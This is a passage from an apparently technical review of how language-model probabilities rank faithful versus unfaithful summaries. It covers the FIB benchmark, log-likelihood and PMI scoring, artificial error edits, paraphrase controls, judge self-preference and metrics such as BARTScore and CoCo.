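The default score in FIB is the average amount by which the article raises the log-probability of a summary token:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \big]$$

Because the logarithm is inside the sum, a single token that the article makes very unlikely can greatly lower the whole summary's score. An improbable summary can still score well on this measure if it is much more improbable without the article.

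The researchers tried three prompts and report the median result. One prompt was the bare article, one put "Summarize:" before it, and one placed it in a sentence beginning "The summary of". On XSum, the full-size BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, scored the gold summary higher in 72.4% of pairs. GPT-J did best, at 75.4%, with only 6 billion parameters. The larger version of T0 was the only model below half, at 46.6%.

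Some of the failures were serious. One article reports that a prize for good governance in Africa had no winner for the fourth time in five years. The gold summary says that nobody had claimed the prize, and BLOOM scored it lower than a summary saying that the African Union had announced the winner.

Larger models did slightly better. OPT, a family released by Meta, went from 69.7% with 1.3 billion parameters to 75.1% with 175 billion. BLOOM went from 68.8% to 72.4%, but the version with 3 billion parameters scored 72.6%. The roughly six pairs for each article share a gold summary, so the 3,124 pairs contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would, and a difference of one or two points between models may be chance.

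Training on summaries made the results worse. T0 and FLAN-T5 both started from T5-LM-Adapt, so one can compare them with the model before the extra training:

| Size | T5-LM-Adapt | FLAN-T5 | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 68.7% | 59.9% | 57.6% |
| 11 billion parameters | 69.8% | 63.7% | 46.6% |

Tam and colleagues suggest that T0 and FLAN-T5 learned from XSum's many unfaithful reference summaries. In another test that supports this, they paired the edited gold summaries with the unfaithful originals. The larger T0 scored the edited version higher only 29.6% of the time, compared with 81.7% for T5-LM-Adapt of the same size. However, T0 and FLAN-T5 also learned many other tasks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of XSum.

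### The same pairs by plain probability

Tam and colleagues also report results for the other three formulas, mostly in an appendix. The table gives the share of pairs in which the gold summary scored higher, for the three models they compare in the main text:

| Score | BLOOM, XSum | OPT-175B, XSum | T0, XSum | BLOOM, CNN/DM | OPT-175B, CNN/DM | T0, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 48.6% | 48.1% | 38.9% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 42.7% |
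| Log-likelihood per token | 32.1% | 34.4% | 33.0% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| PMI | 59.3% | 60.0% | 45.6% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| PMI per token | 72.4% | 75.1% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 11.4% |

On XSum, the choice of formula reverses the conclusion for BLOOM and OPT. By log-likelihood, the 23 models range from 34.4% to 49.3%, and the benefit of size disappears in the BLOOM family, where the smallest model reaches 49.3% and the largest 48.6%. Dividing log-likelihood by length lowers every model's figure, to between 23.9% and 34.4%.

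The FIB paper's main claim, that language models tend to score faithful summaries higher, therefore holds for PMI, which measures how much the article raises a summary's probability, but not for the probability itself. The article usually raises the gold summary's probability more, but the unfaithful summary is often so much more probable without the article that it remains more probable with it. PMI is more useful for detecting errors, but a summarizer normally generates text from $p(y \mid x)$, so the log-likelihood rows show which summaries it is more likely to write.

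Even the 48.6% for BLOOM flatters it, because the figure depends heavily on which system wrote the unfaithful summary. The next table splits BLOOM's XSum results by system. It also includes a control in which the gold summary competes with the system's *faithful* summaries. (The numbers of summaries follow from the reported percentages.)

| Written by | Faithful / unfaithful summaries | LL: gold beats faithful | LL: gold beats unfaithful | PMI per token: gold beats faithful | PMI per token: gold beats unfaithful |
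|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 62 / 438 | 9.7% | 22.1% | 25.8% | 59.6% |
| Distilled PEGASUS | 63 / 437 | 7.9% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 62.9% |
| BART-large | 86 / 414 | 12.8% | 26.1% | 41.9% | 65.0% |
| Distilled BART | 90 / 410 | 17.8% | 32.4% | 51.1% | 65.1% |
| BART-base | 37 / 463 | 40.5% | 54.0% | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| T5-large | 17 / 483 | 64.7% | 73.7% | 70.6% | 85.1% |
| BLOOM-560m | 21 / 479 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 71.4% | 92.7% |

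BLOOM gave the gold summary a higher log-likelihood than 98.1% of the unfaithful summaries from BLOOM-560m. These were probably long, since dividing by length cuts the figure to 50.9%. Without that system, BLOOM's overall log-likelihood result falls from 48.6% to about 40%. It is about 26% against the four systems that wrote faithful summaries most often: the two PEGASUS systems, BART-large and its distilled version (a smaller copy). PMI per token also gives a lower result against these four, about 63% compared with 72.4% overall.

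### The control with faithful machine summaries

A language model might give the gold summary a low score simply because it finds machine-written sentences more predictable than human ones, whether or not they are faithful. The control tests for this by pairing the gold summary with a faithful machine summary. By PMI per token, BLOOM scored the gold summary higher in 46.2% of these pairs, and most of the other models did so in between 40% and 52%, which Tam and colleagues describe as almost at chance. When the machine summary was unfaithful, BLOOM's figure was 26 points higher, so the score does respond to faithfulness.

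The control result is quite different by log-likelihood. The gold summary scored higher in only 24.5% of pairs, so BLOOM also gave most faithful machine summaries a higher probability than the gold summary. This explains part of its poor result on the unfaithful summaries, since BLOOM tends to give machine summaries a higher probability whether or not they are faithful.

However, comparing 24.5% with 48.6% exaggerates the effect of faithfulness. The two weakest systems, T5-large and BLOOM-560m, supplied 31% of the unfaithful summaries but only 10% of the faithful ones, and their summaries are the easiest to beat. If the faithful summaries had come from the seven systems in the same proportions as the unfaithful ones, the control would be at about 37% by log-likelihood and 50% by PMI per token. Unfaithfulness then accounts for a difference of about 12 points by log-likelihood and 22 by PMI.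 These are rough estimates, since T5-large has only 17 faithful summaries, and the articles that a system summarizes correctly may also be easier. Still, the difference is in the same direction in all seven rows of the table. BLOOM's probabilities reflect faithfulness, but they depend much more on which system wrote the text.

### Copied text

On CNN/DailyMail, models rarely scored the gold summary above the unfaithful one. BLOOM did so in 9.6% of pairs according to the paper's text and 9.2% according to the appendix, a difference of two pairs. No model did so in more than 17.7% of pairs. In the control, which paired the gold summary with a faithful copied summary, BLOOM scored the gold summary higher in only 10.8% of pairs, almost the same rate. Tam and colleagues conclude that the models favor text that appears word for word in the article, whether or not it is faithful.

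Copying makes both the probability per token and the PMI very high, as in the worked example with invented numbers. With raw log-likelihood, the gold summary scores higher somewhat more often, 16.6% of the time for BLOOM, probably because the copied summaries are longer and each extra token lowers the log-likelihood. But BLOOM never gave a gold summary a higher log-likelihood than a summary made of the article's first three sentences.

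The network's design may also matter. The six models based on T5 gave the gold summary a higher log-likelihood in 33% to 53% of pairs, compared with 17% to 27% for the other 17 models. Training on summaries doesn't fully explain this gap, because the two T5-LM-Adapt models had no such training and still reached 45.1% and 32.6%. T5 processes the article in a separate part of the network, whereas the GPT, OPT and BLOOM models treat the summary as a continuation of the article, which may make repetition more likely.

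It is doubtful that most of the copied summaries in this test were unfaithful. FIB's examples are clearly misleading. In one, a copied summary names Oliver Minatel, a passenger whom a stranger had tried to choke on a flight, and continues with "the man kept trying to get out of his seat". In the article "the man" is the attacker, but in the summary he seems to be Minatel. Such false references are rare, though. The 457 summaries make up 30.5% of the 1,500 that the 15 systems would have written for 100 articles. This is almost exactly the share in which Zhang and colleagues found any problem, including a pronoun without a referent or an unbalanced impression. Tam and colleagues therefore seem to have counted all summaries with such problems as unfaithful, although many contain only what a reader could infer from the article.

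The 9.6% figure is thus good evidence that language models favor copied text, but weak evidence that they favor false statements. The articles were also probably truncated, because the models processed at most 512 tokens and CNN/DailyMail articles average 781. A gold summary may therefore refer to text the model never received.

### Edited errors and real ones

FIB also allows a comparison of real errors with artificial ones, because Tam and colleagues created two more sets of wrong summaries from the same gold summaries. The first set uses rules from FactCC, a fact checker trained on altered sentences (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*). A program replaces a name, number, date or pronoun with another, or negates a verb. The original program altered sentences from articles. In one example, it changed the football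 coach Guy Luzon to "Charlton coach Bordeaux". It also repeated or deleted random words to imitate the noise in machine-written text, but FIB uses only the swaps and negations.

The second set uses MFMA, a method from *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2022). The method hides many of the names and noun phrases in both the article and the summary, and a network trained to restore such summaries predicts the missing text. In a story about Guus Hiddink, who was coaching Russia and Chelsea, the network replaced "Chelsea" in the human summary with "the country", so the summary said he was "in charge of the country" until the end of the season. If the method hides too little, the network restores the correct text, so Tam and colleagues checked the results by hand and kept only the unfaithful ones.

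The results for XSum, again as the share of pairs in which the gold summary scored higher, are:

| The gold summary competes with | BLOOM, LL | BLOOM, PMI per token | T0, LL | T0, PMI per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfaithful summary by a real system | 48.6% | 72.4% | 38.9% | 46.6% |
| A FactCC edit | 98.5% | 75.1% | 97.9% | 89.8% |
| An MFMA infilling | 78.8% | 88.1% | 78.0% | 83.9% |
| The unedited, unfaithful reference | 70.6% | 84.9% | 34.7% | 29.6% |

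Tam and colleagues conclude from the PMI scores that FactCC edits are about as hard for BLOOM as real errors. But by log-likelihood, BLOOM scored the gold summary above 98.5% of the edits and fewer than half of the real errors. This is the most direct evidence that results from rule-made edits, such as the 96% that Kumar and Cheung found for one summarizer, don't carry over to real systems' mistakes. Part of the gap has nothing to do with facts, though, because an edited summary shares nearly all its words with the gold one, while a real system's summary is a different sentence with the advantages described above.

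PMI does worse than log-likelihood on the edits because it cancels the penalty for bad wording. Tam and colleagues point out that the edits often read badly, and bad wording is improbable with or without the article. Suppose a clumsy swap lowers the summary's log-likelihood by 6 given the article and by 7 without it. Log-likelihood then ranks the gold summary higher, but PMI scores the altered one higher by 1. For pronoun swaps, BLOOM scored the gold summary higher in every pair by log-likelihood, but in only 66.5% of pairs by PMI per token.

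Almost every model could easily reject the MFMA summaries using PMI, which may be partly due to how much text was hidden when the summaries were generated. Tam and colleagues describe hiding 80% of the entities in the article and 60% in the summary. Lee and colleagues had gotten their best results with the reverse, 60% in the article and 80% in the summary, and they warn that hiding too much makes the generated text drift too far from the article.

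Results for the unedited references again depended heavily on the formula. BLOOM's figures were 70.6% by log-likelihood, 26.5% by log-likelihood per token, 53.0% by PMI and 84.9% by PMI per token. Removing an unsupported detail shortens a summary, which usually raises its total log-likelihood, but it can lower the average per token if the deleted words were more predictable than the rest. PMI per token rises because the article does little to raise the probability of a detail it doesn't contain, so the remaining words are those whose probability it raised more.

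Before FIB, Goyal and Durrett (2021) objected in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* that artificial errors differ from real ones. They sorted the errors in 100 BART summaries of XSum articles and found that about 60% were extrinsic, meaning the summary added new content. FactCC can't imitate most of these, because the names and numbers it inserts come from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, systems made fewer errors, mostly by shortening or merging sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in a hospital after a trip there.

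Goyal and Durrett then trained several error detectors on FactCC's edits. The detectors were right more than 90% of the time on new edits of the same kind, 72% to 77% of the time on real CNN/DailyMail summaries, and only 51% to 54% of the time on real XSum summaries, where guessing gives 50%. Trained on 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people, the same detectors reached 66% to 79%. But the best of these got only 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, so real errors from one dataset are also a poor substitute for those from another. These experiments only measure how well the data trains detectors, but FIB's log-likelihood results suggest that edits are also an unfair test of summarizers.

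Better artificial errors may be possible. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a network to fill gaps in human summaries with phrases from the article, and then withheld the correct phrases. A summary about two judges who pleaded guilty to fraud became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". They wanted the true and false versions to match in style, length and vocabulary, as a contrastive test requires. FIB does not include such summaries.

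### Summarizers scoring one another

Most of the 23 models in FIB had no training as summarizers. To test models that did, Tam and colleagues had the seven XSum systems score the gold summaries and the unfaithful summaries that all seven had generated. By log-likelihood, each system ranked the gold summary above its own unfaithful one in at most 4.1% of pairs, except BLOOM-560m, which did so in 37.3%. By log-likelihood per token, no system did so in more than 0.4% of pairs.

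The experiment's design made such poor numbers almost inevitable. Each system wrote its summary by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. Text produced this way nearly always has a high probability under the same model, whether or not it is faithful, so the test only confirms what was already clear from the decoding method.

The scores that systems gave to each other's summaries are more informative. In 30 of the 42 combinations of a scoring system and a different writing system, the unfaithful summary had the higher log-likelihood in most pairs. PEGASUS, for example, ranked the gold summary above BART-large's unfaithful one in only 5.8% of pairs, and BART-large ranked it above PEGASUS's in 5.7%. The full-size BLOOM, without training on XSum, ranked the gold summary above BART-large's in 26.1% of pairs and above PEGASUS's in 22.1%. In the 12 combinations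 that were exceptions, the summaries were written by BLOOM-560m or T5-large.

Here, even PMI per token, the formula most favorable to the summarizers, gave the unfaithful summary the higher score in most pairs for 22 of the 42 combinations. Tam and colleagues write that each system did worst on its own summaries, which is broadly right. By PMI per token, though, BLOOM-560m did worse on three other systems' summaries than on its own, and the distilled PEGASUS did slightly worse on those of the full PEGASUS.

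These seven systems were all trained on XSum's unedited references, most of which add facts that the article doesn't contain. It is therefore not surprising that they give a high probability to one another's additions and a low probability to a gold summary from which the researchers had removed such details. The result applies to summarizers trained on XSum, and the effect may be much weaker in those trained on cleaner data.

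### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of FIB on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which uses length-normalized PMI to compare faithful and unfaithful summaries at successive stages of a model's training. *Towards Typologically Aware Rescoring to Mitigate Unfaithfulness in Lower-Resource Languages* (2025) also has models choose between a faithful and an unfaithful summary. But ChatGPT wrote the faithful summaries and the researchers added the errors by hand, so it is closer to the tests with edited summaries.

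FIB's unfaithful summaries are also becoming dated. Its seven XSum systems were unfaithful 89% of the time by a strict standard. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote unfaithful summaries for 25% of XSum articles, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B for 70%. The two studies may not have applied the same standard, but the size of the difference suggests that a new version of FIB would need new errors as well as new models to score them.

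## Whether wording or familiarity explains the preference

A wrong summary can outscore the gold one just because its wording is more predictable. The tests described so far show signs of this. BLOOM also gave most of the faithful machine-written summaries a higher log-likelihood than the gold ones, and Tam and colleagues found that copied text scored higher whether or not it was faithful. In the 2019 test, half of the winning headlines that the annotator checked had language errors rather than factual ones. Measuring how much of a failure is due to unfaithfulness requires knowing how often a harmless change of wording would also have outscored the gold summary.

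### Rewriting human and machine text

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, measured what small rewrites do to a text's probability. They wanted to detect machine-written text, so they took 500 XSum articles and had language models continue the first 30 tokens of each one. The network T5 then made 100 rewrites of every text, each time replacing random two-word stretches that covered 15% of the words. The measure is the average drop in log-probability from the original $x$ to its rewrites $\tilde{x}$:

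$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \log p(\tilde{x})$$

Rewriting a machine-written article usually lowered its probability by a large amount, because the original lay near a local peak of the model's distribution. The drop tended to be smaller for human articles, and a rewrite of human text can even be more probable than the original.

Averaged over five models, 97% of the time a random machine-written article had a larger drop in log-probability when rewritten than a random human-written one, after correcting for how much the rewrites varied. Without any rewriting, the machine-written article also had a higher log-probability per token 83% of the time. The models sampled their tokens at random, so greedy decoding can't explain this.

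Gold summaries are human text too, so some fluent edits should raise their probability by chance. Clumsy edits are more likely to lower it. Mitchell and colleagues expected random word changes to always lower the probability, and their method worked poorly when random words filled the gaps. Consistent with this, BLOOM gave nearly all FactCC edits, many of which read badly, a lower log-likelihood than the gold summary.

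We can't tell from this experiment how many harmless edits would get a higher probability than a gold summary. It scored whole articles without a source document. T5's rewrites also keep the meaning only roughly, and some probably changed a name or a number.

### Errors that translation systems hardly ever make

A contrastive test can also suggest that a model is prone to errors it would almost never write. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, showed this for English-to-German translation by testing for two mistakes that are very rare in machine translations. One replaces a noun with "Ding" ("thing"), so that the Prague stock market falls "towards thing" instead of towards the close of trading. The other puts a genitive after a preposition that requires the dative, as some Germans do when they try too hard to be correct. For comparison,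 they also tested for a dropped negative prefix "un-" and an omitted clause, both errors that systems do make.

They scored the pairs by length-normalized log-likelihood on a large system and on a small one that had learned from the large system's translations. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct translation scored higher:

| Error | Large system, human text | Large system, machine text | Small system, human text | Small system, machine text |
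|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Dropped "un-" | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Dropped clause | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

On pairs made from human translations, the small system gave the wrong genitive a higher score almost 9% of the time. Judging by this figure alone, one would conclude that the system has a problem with the genitive.

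The effect of human text's unfamiliar style doesn't completely cancel out within a pair, even though the two texts share nearly all their words, because the model has to predict the changed word, and everything after it, from a context it would rarely have produced itself. The small system learned only from machine translations, so human sentences were especially unfamiliar to it. Vamvas and Sennrich measure this unfamiliarity by how far the better-scoring text of a pair falls below the system's own best translation. For the small system, the gap was 2.5 to 2.8 per token with human text and 0.7 to 1.1 with machine text.

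To address this, Vamvas and Sennrich build the pairs from machine translations. Commercial systems translate the source sentences, a partly automatic check confirms that each translation is right on the point being tested, and a program then inserts the error. With these pairs, the false alarms almost disappear, while the dropped clauses, a real weakness, remain at 12% to 14%. But the new test may also be easier. Vamvas and Sennrich discarded translations they couldn't check automatically, which left 180 of 408 examples for "un-", and they acknowledge that this may have removed the difficult contexts. They accept this because they want to predict what a system will write, but they still recommend pairs built from human translations for testing how a model handles unusual text.

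Applying the remedy to summaries would mean editing a machine summary that people have judged faithful. FIB uses machine text only for the unfaithful summary, so each pair still compares a person's writing with a model's.

### One meaning, many wordings

A model can strongly favor the right idea but give a low probability to a particular wording of it. *Surface Form Competition* gives the example of a question about what to use to submerge yourself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't one of the options. The rare phrase "whirlpool bath" can then get a lower probability than the wrong option "puddle".

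A model can also give a wrong word a higher probability than the right one because it splits probability among synonyms. Suppose it gives 0.1 each to "combatants" and five synonyms, and 0.15 to one wrong name. The wrong name then scores higher than the word in the human-written summary, even though the model gives the right idea a total of 0.6, four times the wrong name's probability. Names and numbers have few synonyms, so an inserted name or number may have an advantage over an ordinary noun.

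The ideal comparison would add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning, but nobody can list them all. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the unlisted wordings can be ignored. If the listed options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for every other text. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, the first would still be more probable. This check doesn't help with summaries, because nearly all the probability is on other texts. In the worked example with log-likelihoods of −20 and −18, the two summaries together have a probability of about 0.00000002.

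*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman et al.) avoids the problem by measuring how probable the question is given each answer, so the model always scores the same text. In one example, the model chooses whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of that answer from about −16 to −20. With the reversed method, the log-probability of the bar closing was about −12 with either time.

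In theory PMI does the same thing, because it is symmetric:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$$

For a given document $x$, the last term is constant, so ranking summaries by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable they make the document. A long copied passage makes part of the document almost certain, which is another way to see why PMI favors copying.

The evidence that competition between wordings is the main problem is weaker than Holtzman and colleagues suggest. They write that plain probability does better on the reversed questions, but their results show this for only four of eight models. One did equally well, and three did slightly worse, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. PMI did improve accuracy on most of their datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that PMI helps when the prompt doesn't list the answer options, but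 generally hurts models that benefit from seeing them.

### The paraphrase control

Researchers can separate wording from faithfulness directly by making two kinds of edits to each gold summary. One kind changes the meaning and the other keeps it, and both change about the same number of words in the same place. The researchers then count how often the model assigns each kind of edited summary a higher probability than the gold summary.

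Suppose that in 1,000 articles the wrong edits score above the gold summary 30% of the time, and the faithful paraphrases do so 25% of the time (both figures are invented). Changing the wording alone then accounts for 25 points, which leaves 5 for unfaithfulness to explain. Without the paraphrases, all 30 points could be mistaken for a preference for false statements. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points if the two samples are independent. With only 200 articles it would be about 4.5, and the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

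If wrong edits and paraphrases both ranked above the gold summary 25% of the time, wording would explain all the losses, but the model would be treating a change of meaning like a change of wording. A model that is sensitive to faithfulness should rank wrong edits above the gold summary much less often than paraphrases, say 5% of the time against 25%. The paraphrase control is therefore more informative than the failure rate alone, and it can make a result look worse as well as better. For example, the network GTP gave the altered summary a higher score in only 3.7% of pairs in the 2019 test. That result would look quite good if paraphrases won 25% of the time and bad if they won 3%.

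*Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that paraphrases are rarely exact equivalents, and that there is no theoretical reason for a model to give them equal probabilities. The control doesn't require equal probabilities, but the paraphrases must be as natural as the unfaithful edits. Stilted paraphrases would too rarely get a higher probability than the human-written summaries, which would make unfaithfulness look like a bigger cause of the preference than it is.

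In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on multiple-choice school science questions, using a language model to reword the answers. Replacing only the correct answer with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8% to 14% (the paper's introduction gives 5 to 8 points), and replacing only the wrong answers this way lowered it by about 12% to 13%. These figures overstate the effect of an average rewording, because choosing the best of several paraphrases favors whichever answers are reworded.

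A cleaner experiment compared two models trained on the same English documents, one on the original text and the other on a version translated into Spanish and back. When asked to choose the right continuation of a text, the first model scored 44.5% and the second 40.1%. When each option was scored by its best paraphrase, the results were 41.5% and 42.7%. Both models were trained on the same facts, so the original gap came from the first model's familiarity with the test's wording.

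It is unclear whether anyone has run the control on summaries. FacEval comes closest with its back-translated paraphrases, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often these outscore the original summary. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) also paraphrases summaries, but to test separate fact-checking tools, not a summarizer's probabilities.

### Asking the model which summary is faithful

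Showing a model both summaries and asking which is faithful would avoid the problem of wording. The model then only has to produce "1" or "2", so it doesn't matter how improbable the human-written summary's phrasing is. But a model could pick the faithful summary when asked and still be more likely to write the unfaithful one.

A model can also answer a question wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge, because the question adds other tasks. In an example from Hu and Levy, one can compare the probabilities a model gives "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote these words and ask the model which word comes next. The second method also requires the model to understand the question and report on its own predictions. Hu and Levy therefore argue that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They tested grammar and word choice, not faithfulness.

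For true and false statements about the world, the comparison is less one-sided. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each method ranks a random true statement above a random false one. In English, plain log-likelihood did so 72.5% of the time. Asking the model and using the probability of "True" gave 61.8%, but comparing "True" with "False" gave 74.4%. The paper's own method gave 77.8%. It scores the same statement after a prompt describing a factual statement and again after one describing a non-factual statement, then takes the difference. The wording is identical both times, so much of its effect cancels. One could try the same with prompts for a faithful and an unfaithful summary, though the paper used no source documents.

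Anyone can read the probabilities of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Janeiro and colleagues did so in 2026 with models of up to 120 billion parameters. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied twelve models as judges of other models' answers but could analyze predictability only for the nine with open weights.

### Familiar text and model judges

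Familiarity may also explain some of the bias in models that act as judges, but not all of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favor answers from their own model family, which are also more predictable to them (an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for other answers). Accounting for predictability reduced the measured favoritism by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the favoritism, since the judges may find the same answers both predictable and good.

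Other results point to further causes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges still favored their own answers when only highly predictable answers were compared, clearly in coding but barely in medicine. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a weak correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's choice and the difference in perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) when the answers were in different languages. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), scores changed when only the label naming the author was changed. Familiarity can't explain this, because the text was identical.

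A contrastive test, however, directly scores how predictable a summary is to the model. The difference of 0.69 in log probability per token in *Who Judges Matters* makes each token about twice as probable, and it would add up to 17 over a summary of 25 tokens. A wrong word that is ten thousand times less probable than the right one lowers the total by only about 9. The paper's figure comes from answers rather than summaries, so the size of the effect may differ. But an advantage like this could easily hide a serious error when the two summaries have different writers, as in FIB, although most of it cancels when they differ by only one word.

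## How well probability agrees with human judgements of faithfulness

Much of the problem with contrastive tests comes from comparing texts by different writers. This problem largely disappears when the same summarizer wrote both texts and people have labelled one correct and the other incorrect. On such pairs, a trained summarizer gives the correct sentence a higher probability about as often as people choose it.

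### Two sentences from the same summarizer

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, made such pairs to test entailment models. They used FAS, one of the three systems in Kumar and Cheung's test, to summarize 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. For each article, they sampled five of the 100 summaries that the beam search had kept, and crowdworkers labelled every sentence. From these labels they built 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, about the same content, and included a source sentence with each pair.

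FAS often joins pieces of a sentence that don't belong together. One source sentence reports that a home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary begins "the home was built for inspection". Falke and colleagues tried five entailment models on this example, and all five gave the incorrect summary at least a 96% probability of following from the source. Four rated it above the correct one.

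Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, scored the same pairs with the network BART, after further training on CNN/DailyMail summaries. BARTScore is the length-normalized log-likelihood under another name, so it needs no human labels. Yuan and colleagues also tried giving some tokens more weight than others, but nothing beat equal weights. The table combines their results with those of Falke and colleagues:

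| Method | Correct sentence ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 83.9% |
| BARTScore, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 83.6% |
| BARTScore, then also trained on paraphrases | 78.8% |
| PRISM (probability under a translation network) | 78.0% |
| QAGS (compares answers drawn from summary and source) | 72.1% |
| FactCC | 70.0% |
| BARTScore, no training on summaries | 68.4% |
| ESIM, the best entailment model | 67.6% |

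With 373 pairs, the standard error is about two points, so BARTScore and the crowdworkers are tied, and the lead over FactCC is far too large to be due to chance. A metric could score higher than the crowdworkers' 83.9%. Other crowdworkers supplied the answer key, so some of the 16% that people got "wrong" may be errors in the key.

Training on summaries added 15 points here, whereas in FIB the models trained on summaries did worse. The training data may explain the difference, since unfaithful references are much more common in XSum than in CNN/DailyMail.

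FAS's own ranking of its summaries was much less useful. For 107 of the 200 articles, the five sampled summaries included both correct and incorrect ones. For these articles, the summary that FAS's beam search ranked highest was incorrect 42.1% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a random choice. The standard error is about five points, so FAS may have done little better than chance. One likely reason is that the beam search had already selected all five summaries for their high probability under FAS, which leaves little difference between their scores, whereas BART played no part in that selection. The tasks also differ, because FAS ranked whole summaries and BART ranked only pairs of sentences.

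### Whole summaries, and the gap between datasets

BARTScore does less well when it compares summaries of different articles, and its performance depends heavily on the dataset. Yuan and colleagues used human ratings of 235 machine summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 239 from XSum. The correlation between BARTScore and the ratings was 0.735 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.184 on XSum. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for 54% of the variation in the ratings on CNN/DailyMail and 3% on XSum.

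The model was trained on CNN/DailyMail, so it hadn't learned XSum's style. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a related method using a BART model trained on XSum scored only 0.24 on the same summaries.

An experiment by Song, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency*, suggests another reason. They gave BART either the right article for a summary or a random one, and averaged the probabilities of the summary's nouns, verbs, names and numbers. For summaries that mostly copy, the average was 0.775 with the right article and 0.085 with a random one. For abstractive summaries, it was 0.222 and 0.058. Even with the right article, these words are improbable in an abstractive summary because the writer could have chosen many others, so a low probability is a much weaker sign that a word is unsupported.

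### Subtracting what the model would have guessed

A word can be probable because the article supports it, or because it often follows the words before it. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, tried to remove the second influence. Their method, CoCo, selects the key words of a summary, such as nouns and verbs, and hides the parts of the article that relate to them. It then measures how far the probability of each key word falls. If $K$ is the set of key words and $x'$ is the article with those parts hidden, the score is

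$$\mathrm{CoCo}(y) = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{y_t \in K} \big[ p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') \big]$$

In one example, the article reports that Tiger Woods practiced at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "The American". Hiding the relevant text lowers the probability of "Monday" by 0.63, "Augusta" by 0.41, and "American" by only 0.03. The article doesn't mention Woods's nationality, so the word "American" is unfaithful by the strict definition, even though it is true.

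CoCo resembles PMI but subtracts probabilities rather than their logarithms, so it weights words differently. If hiding the text lowers a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.001, this adds 2.3 to PMI but only 0.009 to CoCo's sum. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 adds 1.1 to PMI and 0.6 to CoCo's sum. A high CoCo score therefore requires words that have a probability near 1 when the model is given the article, and copied words are the most likely to have one.

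CoCo's scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of any method Xie and colleagues compared it with. The correlation was 0.59 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.24 on XSum, compared with 0.49 and 0.20 for the next-best method on each dataset. Hiding the entire article instead of selected sentences still gave 0.55 and 0.20, so choosing what to hide contributed fairly little on CNN/DailyMail.

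The comparison did not include the same network's plain log-likelihood, so it doesn't show what difference the subtraction made. The missing number can't be taken from the BARTScore paper either. The question-answering method QAGS has a correlation of 0.545 with the CNN/DailyMail ratings in that paper but 0.314 in the CoCo paper, so the two papers must have calculated something differently.

A fairer comparison comes from Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, who used the same BART networks as BARTScore. They start from the average log-likelihood and subtract a penalty for tokens that the model expected without the article. If a token has probability $p$ with the article and $q$ without it, the penalty is

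$$(1 - p)\,\big(1 - (p - q)\big)$$

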